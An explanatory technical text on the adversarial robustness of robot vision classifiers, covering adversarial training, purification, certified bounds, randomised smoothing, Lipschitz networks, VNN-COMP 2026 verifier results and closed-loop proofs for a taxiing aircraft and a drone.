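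In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more robust to ordinary disturbances concentrated in fine detail, such as noise, but less robust to broad, smooth ones, such as fog. This fits how the training works, since it teaches a network to ignore fine patterns and rely on coarse ones, which fog obscures. Outdoor robots encounter fog far more often than attacks, so their developers would need to test for both.

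### Purification and other rivals

Input purification cleans the image before it reaches the classifier. One version adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Another passes the image through a learned compression program, which discards detail that real photographs rarely contain. Developers could add purification to a robot without retraining its classifier, but running a generative model on every frame takes time.

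Attackers can also target the cleaning step, and some of these defences have only hidden the gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests several compression programs against adaptive attacks. One, Hyperprior, did well when the attacker used gradients computed through the program itself, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attacker used gradients from a substitute network or no gradients at all. A second program, designed to produce realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. Attacks on this program usually worked best with the true gradients, as expected if the defence does not hide them. At 16 levels, however, the substitute gradients sometimes worked better, so the result is less certain for large perturbations.

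A third approach relies on the network's design. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a network from units that behave like coupled pendulums, so neighbouring units pull an outlier back into step. They first trained it to predict one altered view of a picture from another, without any adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, against perturbations of eight levels, its robust accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 71.3% for DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model.

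Those figures are not comparable with the 75% for adversarial training. The network starts each run from a random state, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. They also tested it with black-box and transfer attacks. Randomness has made weak defences look strong before. The network's robustness is also sensitive to the number of dimensions in which each unit rotates. When the researchers increased this from two to four, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell sharply. Until other groups have designed attacks for this network, its score is weaker evidence than a similar score for adversarial training, which has withstood nearly a decade of such attacks.

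### Tests on robot tasks

A robot acts on a stream of predictions, so the pattern of its errors can matter as much as their number. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued, from proofs and a robot experiment, that adversarial training itself introduces three types of error into a neural controller. Transient errors are brief, systematic errors persist, and conditional errors appear only in certain situations.

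In a closed loop, a robot that steers back toward the middle of a corridor can recover from a transient error, but a systematic error can push it into the wall, as a constant attack would. A conditional error might be harder to find, since the robot could pass every test in a bright corridor and then drift in a dim one. Average accuracy on separate images does not distinguish between these kinds of error.

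In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tried newer training methods on driving a car, steering a mobile robot and recognising hand gestures. The methods improved the tradeoff somewhat, but the loss in ordinary performance still outweighed the gain in robustness by about a factor of ten.

These results are good evidence against adding adversarial training to a robot by default. They are weaker evidence about the best current models, because the gains from hundreds of millions of generated images and from billion-parameter networks came later. The comparison also depends on how often attacks occur. By Raff and colleagues' calculation, one very harmful attack per million inputs justifies an accuracy loss of only about 0.1 percentage points. The average loss for the same ImageNet design is 85 times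 that. A robot that guards something valuable might face far more attacks, which could make adversarial training worthwhile.

Testing adversarial training on robots with frozen networks would take less computation. Melis and colleagues concluded that the iCub's weakness lay in its network, not in the simple classifier on top. Anyone can download adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, which gives their use as a starting point for new tasks as one reason to study them. Developers could replace the iCub's original network with one of these, retrain the simple classifier on the same household objects, and measure accuracy with and without an attack. The robot could still learn a new object in seconds, because the adversarial training would already have been done on other people's photographs.

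## Proofs that a classifier cannot be fooled within a budget

Testing an adversarially trained network on the iCub would measure how well it resists known attacks, but a stronger attack might still succeed. Certification removes this doubt by proving that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the classifier's output. However, the networks that allow such proofs make many more mistakes on unaltered images.

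### What a certificate states

A certificate applies to one network, one image x, one norm and one budget ε. It states that the network gives the same label to every image x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Developers usually compute certificates for stored test images with known labels, to measure certified accuracy. A robot could also compute them as it runs. If a frame is certified against changes of up to eight brightness levels, and an attacker changed it by no more than that, the original frame lies within the certified region. The robot therefore gives the same answer as it would have without the attack, although that answer may be wrong.

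The certificate does not cover a sticker, a one-pixel shift of the picture or any other change that exceeds the budget. Even within the budget, keeping the same label can be wrong. The certified digit classifier, for example, kept its answers after the digits themselves had changed.

Most proofs also assume the network's arithmetic is exact, although computers round their results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that an image very close to a decision boundary can change class depending on the software that runs the network.

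### Carrying intervals through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it. It then computes the range of every number in each layer, through to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image has a certificate.

The result is exact for a linear classifier. The four-value mug-or-bowl classifier gives its image a score of 0.2, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 8. With a budget of 0.02, the score can move by at most 0.16, so it stays between 0.04 and 0.36 and the answer is still "mug".

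A second layer makes the method less precise. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes two intermediate values, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. It sets either one to zero if it is negative, and its score is a − b − 0.5, where a positive score means "mug". The image (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
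2. a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0 and 0.4. Neither can be negative, so setting negative values to zero has no effect.
3. The lowest score is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the highest is 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The lower end is negative, so the method gives no certificate. Yet no attack within this budget can succeed, because b is never negative and the score is therefore (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. Interval propagation misses this because it combines the lowest a, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest b, which needs x₁ = 0.7. No change smaller than 0.15 can fool the network, but interval propagation can certify only changes smaller than 0.075.

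These errors build up with depth. Suppose one layer replaces two values with their sum and difference, and the next recovers the original values by taking the sum and difference again and halving both. Together the two layers leave the values unchanged, but they double the width of each interval. After ten such pairs, an uncertainty of one brightness level grows to 1,024 levels.

### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

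Linear bound propagation tracks how each number depends on the inputs. In the example with a budget of 0.1, it keeps the expression 2x₂ − 0.5 and finds the correct minimum of 0.1.

It loses precision when a value might be either positive or negative. With a budget of 0.14, b lies between −0.08 and 0.48, and setting negative values to zero puts a bend in the function. The method covers the bend with a straight line that is never too low:

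b after the bend ≤ (6/7) × (b + 0.08).

Substituting this into the score gives a lower bound of x₁/7 + 13x₂/7 − 0.569. The minimum of this bound is −0.02, so the proof narrowly fails.

A verifier can then split the problem into two cases by the sign of b. If b is positive, the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. If b is negative, it becomes zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.22. Both minimums are positive, so the image has a certificate.

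| Method, with a budget of 0.14 | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.26 |
| Linear bounds | −0.02 |
| Linear bounds with two cases | 0.02 |

A branch-and-bound verifier computes bounds, splits any case it can't settle, and discards each case once its bound is positive. With enough time, it either proves that no perturbation within the budget fools the classifier or finds one that does. But 50 uncertain units allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, and De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

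### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on a common set of problems. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. α,β-CROWN won in July 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make the final bound as tight as possible. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

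Many of these problems concern small networks with a handful of inputs. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on several sets of image problems.

| Network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Six networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
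| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The contributors often chose images that were hard to certify or attack, so these figures are not certified accuracies. For the transformers, they removed both the images that a simple method could certify and those on which an attack had succeeded.

Verifiers can handle a network of realistic size, such as VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values. But in some of the 18 verification problems for VGG-16, the attacker can change only one pixel, so the proofs don't show that the network is robust to the usual budgets.

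The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to vehicles, and it is poor because no tool proved any image safe. The networks use weights of only +1 and −1, which suits small onboard computers, and the two more accurate ones classify over 95% of unaltered German signs correctly. Each budget (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15) had nine problems. The 36 problems that failed may be those with a budget of 3 or more, since there are also 36 of these.

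Verifiers can have bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner, but it gave ten incorrect results on other problems. The transformer set contains few or no images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed there. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

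Branch-and-bound is also limited by its speed, so it is a way of testing a robot's classifier before use. The organisers allowed an average of six minutes for each of the 60 problems on networks trained for certification, while a robot's camera may deliver 30 frames a second. Interval propagation takes only about as long as running the network twice, so a robot could do it while operating if its network kept the intervals narrow.

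### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, even when no known attack fools them. Certified training makes proofs easier by computing the loss from the bounds. In the two-input example with a budget of 0.1, the score is 0.3 on the original image (a loss of 0.55), 0.1 under the worst attack (0.64) and −0.1 at the lower bound given by the intervals (0.74). Adversarial training lowers the worst-attack loss, or an underestimate of it if the attack is weak. Interval training lowers the loss at the interval bound, which also pushes the network toward weights that keep the intervals narrow.

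Oddly, loose intervals have worked better for training than tighter linear bounds. One explanation is that tight bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it hard for training to follow the gradient. Training on intervals alone, however, costs a lot of clean accuracy. More recent methods mix the two losses:

α × (loss from the intervals) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

This formula is called MTL-IBP. Another method, SABR, computes intervals for a small box around an adversarial image instead of for the whole budget. With both methods, the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper limit, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the finished network.

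*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, a method that adds a teacher network. (Matteo Melis is not the Melis of the iCub study.) The teacher is first trained adversarially. A second network of the same design then learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, while the interval loss keeps it certifiable. One of the test sets is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs.

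| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two levels | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, eight levels | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, one level | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

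At eight levels, the true robustness of the AD-CERT network is between 35.8% and 36.7%, so the bounds from proof and attack are close. The teacher's is between roughly zero and 42.0%. The zeros are rough estimates from the first ten images of each test, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. With so few images, the share it could certify might be as high as a quarter.

In the paper's comparison, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a budget of eight levels is 40.4%, achieved by SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its outputs change with its input. No known proof comes close to confirming the 75% accuracy that the best adversarially trained networks keep under AutoAttack.

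Progress in certified training is also slower than individual papers suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers usually report one setting per method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs and found that earlier papers had often tuned their methods poorly. In this comparison, recent advances looked much smaller, especially for larger budgets. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

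The competition's figures support this. One of its networks, trained with MTL-IBP for a budget of two intensity levels, has 83.5% clean accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. AD-CERT is newer but scores lower on both measures. Melis and colleagues had compared AD-CERT with a weaker MTL-IBP network, which had 78.8% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy.

The Belfast group's comparison with De Palma's method, CC-Dist, has a similar weakness. CC-Dist also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but it copies the teacher's deep features. When the group trained both methods with AD-CERT's settings, CC-Dist reached a certified accuracy of 59.8% at two levels and AD-CERT reached 65.2%. De Palma had obtained 64.6% with CC-Dist, with a higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT's.

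Larger networks don't always have higher certified accuracy, because they are harder to verify. A wider version of the competition's CIFAR-10 network had higher clean accuracy (85.4%) than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, so the wider network might still be more robust. Those timeouts alone used about 398 hours of computing.

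### Random noise and a majority vote

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size because it never looks inside it. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the resulting classifier as

g(x) = the class y with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = y,

where f is the original network and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for each pixel value.

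Suppose the classifier f labels at least a share p of the noisy copies "mug", and p is more than half. An attacker shifts the image by an L2 distance R, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by R. The guarantee has to hold even if f's labels are arranged in the worst possible way for this shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that in this worst case a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates "mug" from everything else.

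Only the noise along the direction of the shift then matters, and it follows a one-dimensional bell curve. For a share p of the copies to fall on the "mug" side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. After the shift, the boundary is closer by R. More than half of the copies are still labelled "mug" as long as the image has not crossed the boundary, so the certified L2 radius is

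R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.64/388 per value, or about 0.4 of a brightness level. It also covers a change of one level to any 26,000 values. But turning a single pixel from black to white has an L2 norm of 1.73, which exceeds the limit of 0.64, so the certificate does not cover a sticker that does this to even one pixel.

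More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the copies harder to recognise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 128 brightness levels, would ruin an ordinary classifier's accuracy.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. A common choice is 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.9. If the sample has only 100 copies and they all get the same label, the radius is 0.75.

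A robot whose computer classifies 1,000 images a second would need 100 seconds to certify one frame with 100,000 copies. At one metre a second, it would travel 100 metres in that time. To certify 30 frames a second, it would have to classify three million images a second. With 100 copies, each frame would take a tenth of a second, which may be fast enough for a slow robot, but the certificates would be weaker. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each frame, so an hour of video at 30 frames a second could contain about 108 false certificates.

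Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the radius formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. They used existing models without retraining them, but each copy must pass through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

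*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the added noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images slightly different from those it was trained on. The paper reports that training the classifier to handle this difference gave the highest certified accuracy so far on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

### Networks that limit how fast outputs change

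Certifying a robot's classifier would take almost no extra computation if there were a known limit on how fast its scores change with the input. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K × d. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a K-Lipschitz score s, its answer therefore stays the same within an L2 radius of |s|/K. For example, if the score is 0.3 and K is 1, the radius is 0.3.

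Multiplying the limits of AlexNet's layers gave about 790,000, which would reduce the radius for a score of 10 to about 0.00001. Designers avoid such a small radius by giving every layer a limit of 1, so that the product is also 1.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest such networks so far, with up to two billion parameters. Each block multiplies its input by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It also replaces some values with their absolute values, which can't increase the distance between two inputs. To combine neighbouring parts of the picture, it shifts some channels by one position instead of using ordinary convolution filters. The paper proves that a filter applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, and such a filter only shifts the picture.

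The weights also have to stay orthogonal during training. Earlier designs enforced this with heavy computation at every step. LipNeXt uses a faster approximation for each small update and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

For ImageNet, the researchers trained separate networks for two budgets:

| L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
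| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the larger budget, the best earlier network of this kind in the paper's comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. The paper's reported gain of three percentage points at the smaller budget is less impressive than it looks, because an earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% with the help of generated images. Certified accuracy was still rising with the network's width, but adding layers beyond 64 did not help.

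Smoothing gives much better ImageNet results, with 71% at a radius of 0.5. But a Lipschitz-limited network needs only one pass per frame, and its certificate has no risk of sampling error. The certificate does assume that every layer keeps its limit of 1 exactly, although computers store rounded weights. An L2 budget of 0.14 is also tiny, allowing a change of less than a tenth of a brightness level per value when spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values. The 43% error rate on ordinary photographs is a bigger problem for a robot than attacks are.

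### From single images to a taxiing aircraft

Certifying each camera frame separately doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay on course. A proof that it will has to cover every picture the camera might take along the way, and there is no formula for the set of those pictures.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They replaced the camera with a second network, the generator, which they trained to draw what the camera would see. In the version used in the competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the two networks gives a single network with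 these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

The proof then proceeds in steps. Suppose the aircraft is 2 to 3 metres from the centre line, pointing 2 to 4 degrees toward it and moving at 5 metres a second:

1. The verifier computes the range of steering commands for all positions and headings in this set and for all values of the other two inputs.
2. The equations of motion give the possible positions a second later. At 2 degrees the aircraft moves 0.17 metres sideways, and at 4 degrees 0.35 metres, so it is now between 1.65 and 2.83 metres from the line.
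3. The steering commands give the range of new headings in the same way.
4. The verifier repeats the calculation from the new set. If no set ever reaches the edge, the aircraft stays on the tarmac.

Katz and colleagues proved that their controller keeps the aircraft on the tarmac and guides it toward the centre. Verifiers now handle such joined networks easily. Nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 problems based on this aircraft, which involve checking whether the steering stays close to a simple linear formula. They proved that it does in 59 problems and found a counterexample in the other.

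The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. A skid mark or wet patch that the generator never learned to produce could lead to a different steering command. The guarantee also gives no protection against adversarial perturbations, because four numbers can't describe a pattern spread over thousands of pixels. It does show that the controller, when undisturbed, recovers from the errors it makes on ordinary images.

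The competition includes a related problem for cars. A generator draws the view of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The winner proved that the estimate stays within a set range in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

### Guarantees against camera movement

A mobile robot's camera is never exactly where it was in the training pictures. Hanjiang Hu, Zuxin Liu and colleagues certified classifiers against camera movement in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022). They used MetaRoom, a set of indoor scenes with dense three-dimensional maps that let a program draw the view from any nearby position.

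One method uses randomised smoothing with random camera movements instead of pixel noise. It renders the view from many slightly different positions, classifies each image and takes a majority vote. The certified radius is therefore a distance in metres or an angle. For movements of up to 10 centimetres toward or away from the object, certified accuracy was 81.7%.

VNN-COMP uses the same scenes but tests much smaller movements. Its version records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during a movement, and the verifier must cover every combination of values within those ranges. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found six counterexamples, for movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at one metre a second, with a camera running at 30 frames a second, travels 3.3 centimetres between frames, which is over 3,000 times as far as a hundredth of a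 millimetre.

Much of the gap comes from how the two methods describe movement. A moving camera changes all the pixels together, but the competition's version lets each pixel change independently, so it includes many images no camera could take. Smoothing excludes those images by describing the movement with a single number, but it needs an accurate map to render the views, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Both methods assume that nothing else in the scene changes.

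### Proofs that a machine stays under control

Newer closed-loop proofs mostly leave out the camera and give the controller the robot's position and speed as numbers. One set of 80 competition problems concerns a simplified two-dimensional drone. The proofs use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the drone. If that number always falls as the drone moves, the drone must settle at its target. The winner and Vibecheck each solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12, while no other tool solved more than nine.

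The whole network in these problems has 275 parameters and six inputs. It includes a small network that approximates the drone's physics, so the guarantee holds for a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate. The guarantee does not cover wind or worn propellers unless the designers model them.

Another set tests whether a controller keeps a system within safe limits from every state in a certified region, for tasks described by two to six numbers. The winner proved six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples to the other six.

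A proof that a camera-steered robot is safe from faint perturbations would have to combine these methods. At each step, the verifier would have to consider every image the generator can produce and every change to its pixels that the budget allows. The problem would again have thousands of inputs, and any looseness in the bounds would enlarge the set of possible positions from which the next step starts. Designers could limit this growth by using a steering network with a low Lipschitz limit, so that a small change to the image could cause only a small change in steering.
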